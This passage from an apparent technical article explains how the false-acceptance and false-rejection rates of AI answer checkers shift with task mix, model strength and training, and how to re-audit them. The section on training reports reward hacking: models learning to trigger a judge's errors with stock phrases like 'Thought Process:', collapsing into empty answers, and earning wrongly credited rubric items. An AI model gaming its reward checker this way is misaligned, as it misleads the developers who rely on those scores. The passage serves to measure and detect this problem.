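A developer who has audited a checker will want to reuse the results, perhaps for a new model or a new set of tasks. This is risky because *a* is an average over wrong answers and *r* over correct ones, so both can change with the answers even if the checker stays the same.

### When only the mix changes

Suppose half of the 10,000 answers in the running example come from easy tasks and half from hard ones:

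| Tasks | Share correct | *a* | *r* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 80% | 2% | 5% |
| Hard | 40% | 6% | 20% |

Of the 4,000 wrong answers, 1,000 are on easy tasks and 3,000 on hard ones, so *a* is 0.25 × 2% + 0.75 × 6% = 5%. Of the 6,000 correct answers, two thirds are on easy tasks, so *r* is 10%. The averages shift if the tasks or the model change, even if the checker's rates on easy and hard tasks stay fixed:

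| Answers | Share correct | *a* | *r* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original mix | 60% | 5.0% | 10.0% |
| Four fifths of the tasks are hard | 48% | 5.7% | 15.0% |
| Original tasks, but a stronger model solves every easy one and 60% of the hard ones | 80% | 6.0% | 10.6% |

In the second row, the pass rate is 43.8%. The Rogan-Gladen correction with the old averages would put the share correct at 45.6% instead of 48%. A developer who had kept separate rates for easy and hard tasks could correct each group's pass rate separately and get exactly 48% without any new labels, provided the rates within each group stay the same.

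### Harder problems and stronger models

In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models judge one another's solutions to problems in mathematics, general knowledge and logical reasoning. The checkers saw each problem and solution but no reference answer.

The researchers divided the problems into four equal groups according to how often the 15 models solved them. According to Gupta and Joshi, the checkers rejected 49.0% of correct answers in the hardest quarter and 0.6% in the easiest. One reason is that a model used as a checker often solves the problem itself and compares the results. In one problem, Alice and Bob have identical bags of five differently coloured balls. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, Bob moves a random ball back, and the question is how likely the bags are to match again. A small model correctly answered 1/3, but GPT-4o calculated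 1/5 and rejected the answer. GPT-4o had made a mistake in its own solution in 39.1% of its false rejections on hard problems.

False acceptances depended more on which model had written the answer. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B caught 68% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B, so its *a* was 32% and 83% respectively. The comparison used only problems that every model had got wrong at least once, so a different mix of tasks cannot explain the gap.

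Weaker models make more mistakes that are easy to spot. When asked for the chance that two randomly chosen primes have an even sum, Llama-3.1-8B wrote that 2 plus an odd prime is odd, but then counted that case as even and gave the chance as 100%. Stronger models' wrong solutions are more often internally consistent, so a checker has fewer signs of error to detect.

Using the weak model's *a* for the strong model would greatly overestimate the strong model's accuracy. Suppose the strong model is right 60% of the time and the checker rejects 5% of its correct answers. With the strong model's *a* at 83%, the checker passes 90% of its answers. A developer who corrected that pass rate using the weak model's *a* of 32% would estimate the strong model's accuracy at 92% instead of 60%.

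An exact answer matcher should be less affected because it checks only the final answer, so a persuasive solution with the wrong final number still fails. The pattern seems robust for model judges, since Zhou and colleagues also found it with two other prompts and with reasoning models that generate long reasoning before giving a verdict.

Models trained specifically as judges have the same problem. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained nine judges to pick the correct answer from a pair, using answers from older models that solved 17% to 26% of a set of competition-style mathematics problems. All nine were less accurate on answers from newer models that solved 42% to 50%. Training on the newer models' answers instead raised accuracy on those answers in every case, by up to 7.6 percentage points, so at least part of the loss came from outdated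 training data. Nearly all the judges also did worse on questions that were not in their training data, so an audit that reuses the training questions would overstate a judge's accuracy.

### What training does to the rates

Training a model against a checker deliberately shifts its answers toward whatever the checker accepts. Wrong answers that pass every time become more common, while wrong answers that fail become rarer. The checker's random errors do not spread in this way, because the checker does not reliably make the same error when the model repeats an answer.

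This can raise *a* even if the model learns no tricks. Suppose the checker in the running example always gives the same verdict on the same kind of answer. Training makes every kind of accepted answer one and a half times as common, and every kind of rejected answer shrinks in proportion:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and accepted | 54% | 81% |
| Correct and rejected | 6% | 2.2% |
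| Wrong and accepted | 2% | 3% |
| Wrong and rejected | 38% | 13.8% |
| *a* | 5% | 18% |
| *r* | 10% | 2.6% |
| Share of accepted answers that are wrong | 3.6% | 3.6% |

The pass rate is now 84%. Correcting it with the old rates gives a share correct of 93%, but the true figure is 83%.

If the model finds a way to trigger the checker's errors, wrong accepted answers multiply faster than correct ones, and the figures in the last row of the table rise too. Gupta and Joshi describe a judge that stock opening phrases could fool. Once a model had trained against this judge, 94% of the model's outputs consisted of the words "Thought Process:". In another experiment, 5 of 10 training runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers, which the model settled on within about 170 steps.

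*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) tracked a judge's mistakes during training. A small model, Qwen2.5-7B, learned to answer medical and science questions while the judge scored its responses against a rubric, a list of criteria for each question. Every 25 steps, the researchers looked at the criteria the judge had newly credited since the previous check. They counted a credit as wrong if three stronger models from different companies all rejected it.

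| Judge used in training | Wrong share of new credits, medicine | Wrong share of new credits, science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weaker) | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (stronger) | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

These shares are different from *a* and could rise even if the judge's error rates stayed constant. Late in training, the model makes fewer real improvements but the judge still credits some criteria by mistake, so mistakes make up more of the new credits. The scores are better evidence that the weaker judge's errors grew, because the weaker judge's scores kept rising after the three stronger models' scores had levelled off. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with the weaker judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the model trained with the stronger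 judge was still improving at the end.

The checker made nearly the same kinds of mistake throughout training. In 36% of the cases where it wrongly gave credit, for example, the criterion required several things and the response supplied only some. An audit before training could have revealed this weakness, but not how common it would become.

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* found no such growth with unit tests. The study trained three small models on 250 short programming exercises with about three tests each, then re-checked the accepted programs with a separate suite of about a hundred tests per exercise. For the main model, the larger suite rejected 14.5% of accepted programs in the first quarter of a 400-step run and 15.2% in the last. The study then trained the other two models for 800 steps, and the results met none of the criteria for growth set in advance. The evidence is weaker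 for one of them, because its experiment had a 63% chance of missing a rise of about four points.

Most of the errors were present before training. At that point, the researchers sampled 16 programs per exercise and measured how often the original tests accepted a program that the larger suite rejected. This rate predicted well which exercises would produce wrongly accepted programs during training (rank correlation 0.80).

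The share of accepted programs that were wrong stayed flat during the 800-step runs. That share also stayed flat in the worked example above, even though *a* more than tripled. Correct programs became more common during the runs, so *a* may well have risen there too.

The two studies probably differ because a model can trigger one checker's errors more easily than the other's. A weak test suite accepts certain wrong programs on certain exercises. A correct program earns the same reward, so training favours the wrong one only when none of the model's accepted attempts is correct. A lenient judge can make the same mistake on almost any question, so a habit such as mentioning a topic without the required detail can earn reward across many questions. The coding models also had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and a more capable model might find more ways to exploit the tests.

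### When an old calibration carries over

The Rogan-Gladen correction can reuse old labels after the share of correct answers changes, but only if *a* and *r* stay the same. Hui and Walter's method makes the same assumption, which holds if verdicts depend only on whether an answer is correct. In a simulation by Lee and colleagues, the correction stayed unbiased when half of the new answers were correct and the share correct in the old labelled set ranged from 25% to 75%. But the simulation kept the error rates fixed, so it doesn't show that real judges meet this condition. Results from Zhou and colleagues suggest that judges without reference answers often don't.

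Fiedler tested what happens when the condition fails. Two judges assessed answers from two models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 12B, to multiple-choice questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro. Fiedler estimated the judges' error rates from labelled Qwen answers and used them to correct the scores of both models, as a developer might when a new model arrives and there is no budget for more labels. These are the results for biology with Mistral Large as the judge:

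| | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|
| True share correct | 71.8% | 76.6% |
| Judge's *a* | 60.5% | 65.2% |
| Judge's *r* | 1.2% | 25.4% |
| Pass rate | 82.6% | 69.9% |
| Share correct after correction with Qwen's rates | 57.7% | 24.4% |

Gemma was actually 4.8 points better, but the raw pass rates put it 12.7 points behind. The correction increased the error, putting Gemma 33 points behind with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 points. Because that whole interval had Gemma behind, it gave false confidence in the wrong answer.

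With plenty of labels, the error from reusing old rates is

error in *q* = [(1 − *q*)(*a*(new) − *a*(old)) − *q*(*r*(new) − *r*(old))]/*J*(old)

For Gemma this is (0.234 × 0.047 − 0.766 × 0.242)/0.38, or about −46 points, which accounts for most of the 52-point error. Nearly all of those 46 points come from the change in *r*. When Fiedler used separate labels for each model with tuned prediction-powered inference, the estimated gap had the right sign but was about 14 points.

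Fiedler recommends comparing *J* between the two models before sharing a calibration. In biology, the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero, which was a clear warning against sharing. In mathematics it included zero, yet the shared calibration still turned a true lead of 0.3 points for Gemma into a deficit of 8.9 points. Comparing *a* and *r* separately would have helped here, because Mistral Large rejected 11.3% of Gemma's correct answers and 5.3% of Qwen's, and the interval for that difference (2 to 10 points) excludes zero. With the second judge, even the separate comparisons showed no significant difference, but the shared calibration produced a false deficit of 5.7 points. Finding no significant change is therefore not enough to justify reusing old rates.

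### Measuring the rates again

A sensible time to re-estimate is whenever the model, the tasks, the answer format or the checker changes, and at regular intervals during training. The procedure builds on the audits described earlier:

1. Draw a fresh random sample of current answers from both the accepted and the rejected pile, preferably with one answer per task. Old labelled answers only show how the checker handles the old model.
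2. Record which model wrote each answer and how hard the task is, and estimate *a* and *r* separately for each group.
3. Compare each rate with its old value, allowing for the sampling error in both audits.
4. Correct each group's pass rate with that group's own rates, then weight the results by the current mix.

Difficulty can be measured without labels. Zhou and colleagues had a small model answer each question eight times and calculated how much its answers varied. If a share *s*₁ of the answers give one result, *s*₂ another, and so on, the difficulty score is

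−(*s*₁ log *s*₁ + *s*₂ log *s*₂ + …)/log 8

The score is 0 if all eight answers agree and 1 if they are all different. It is 0.58 if four agree, two others agree with each other, and the last two are each unique. The link between difficulty and false rejections also appeared with this score.

For step 3, a change in *r* exceeds sampling noise at the usual 95% level if

|*r*(new) − *r*(old)| > 1.96 × √(SE(new)² + SE(old)²)

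where SE is the standard error of each estimate. The same rule works for *a*. Suppose the old audit found that the checker had rejected 24 of 240 correct answers (10%) and the new one finds 36 of 240 (15%). The standard errors are 1.9 and 2.3 points, so the threshold is 5.9 points, and a 5-point rise could be chance. With 480 correct answers in each audit, the threshold would be 4.2 points and the same rise would count as a change. An 80% chance of detecting a rise of this size takes about 690 correct answers per audit. If an audit finds only a handful of errors, Fisher's exact test is more reliable than this formula.

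Testing groups separately means more comparisons and so more false alarms. Two error rates in each of four groups make eight comparisons. If these are independent, the chance that at least one crosses the 1.96 threshold by luck is about 34%. Raising the threshold to 2.73 lowers that chance to about 5%.

Fiedler's results show that a change too small to detect may still be large enough to matter. In the example with 240 correct answers per audit, the interval for the change in *r* runs from −0.9 to 10.9 points. If the true change were at the upper end, correcting with the old rate would make the estimated share of correct answers nearly 8 points too low. The developer should therefore keep the old rate only if every change in the interval would be harmless. Otherwise, the developer should use the new audit alone, despite its wider margin, or label more answers.

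Signals that take less work than an audit can show when one is due. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes grading a model's responses every 20 training steps with both the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family. It argues that a fixed bias would shift a judge's scores by a constant, so a widening gap between the two judges' scores shows that the model is exploiting the training judge. Fixed error rates, however, inflate low scores and deflate high ones. With the MATH-500 judge's rates, an overestimate of 8.7 points when half of the answers are correct would become an underestimate of 6.2 points when 80% are. If the stronger judge is close to the truth and its scores are rising, even a constant gap suggests that the training judge's error rates have changed.

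Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that needs no second judge. They have the model write responses with the rubric in view, then measure how much the model's probability of producing those responses falls when the rubric is removed. In all four of their main training runs, this drop was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the three stronger models' scores peaked. Developers can also rerun worst-case probes to check whether a known trick still fools the checker, but these don't measure how often the model uses the trick.
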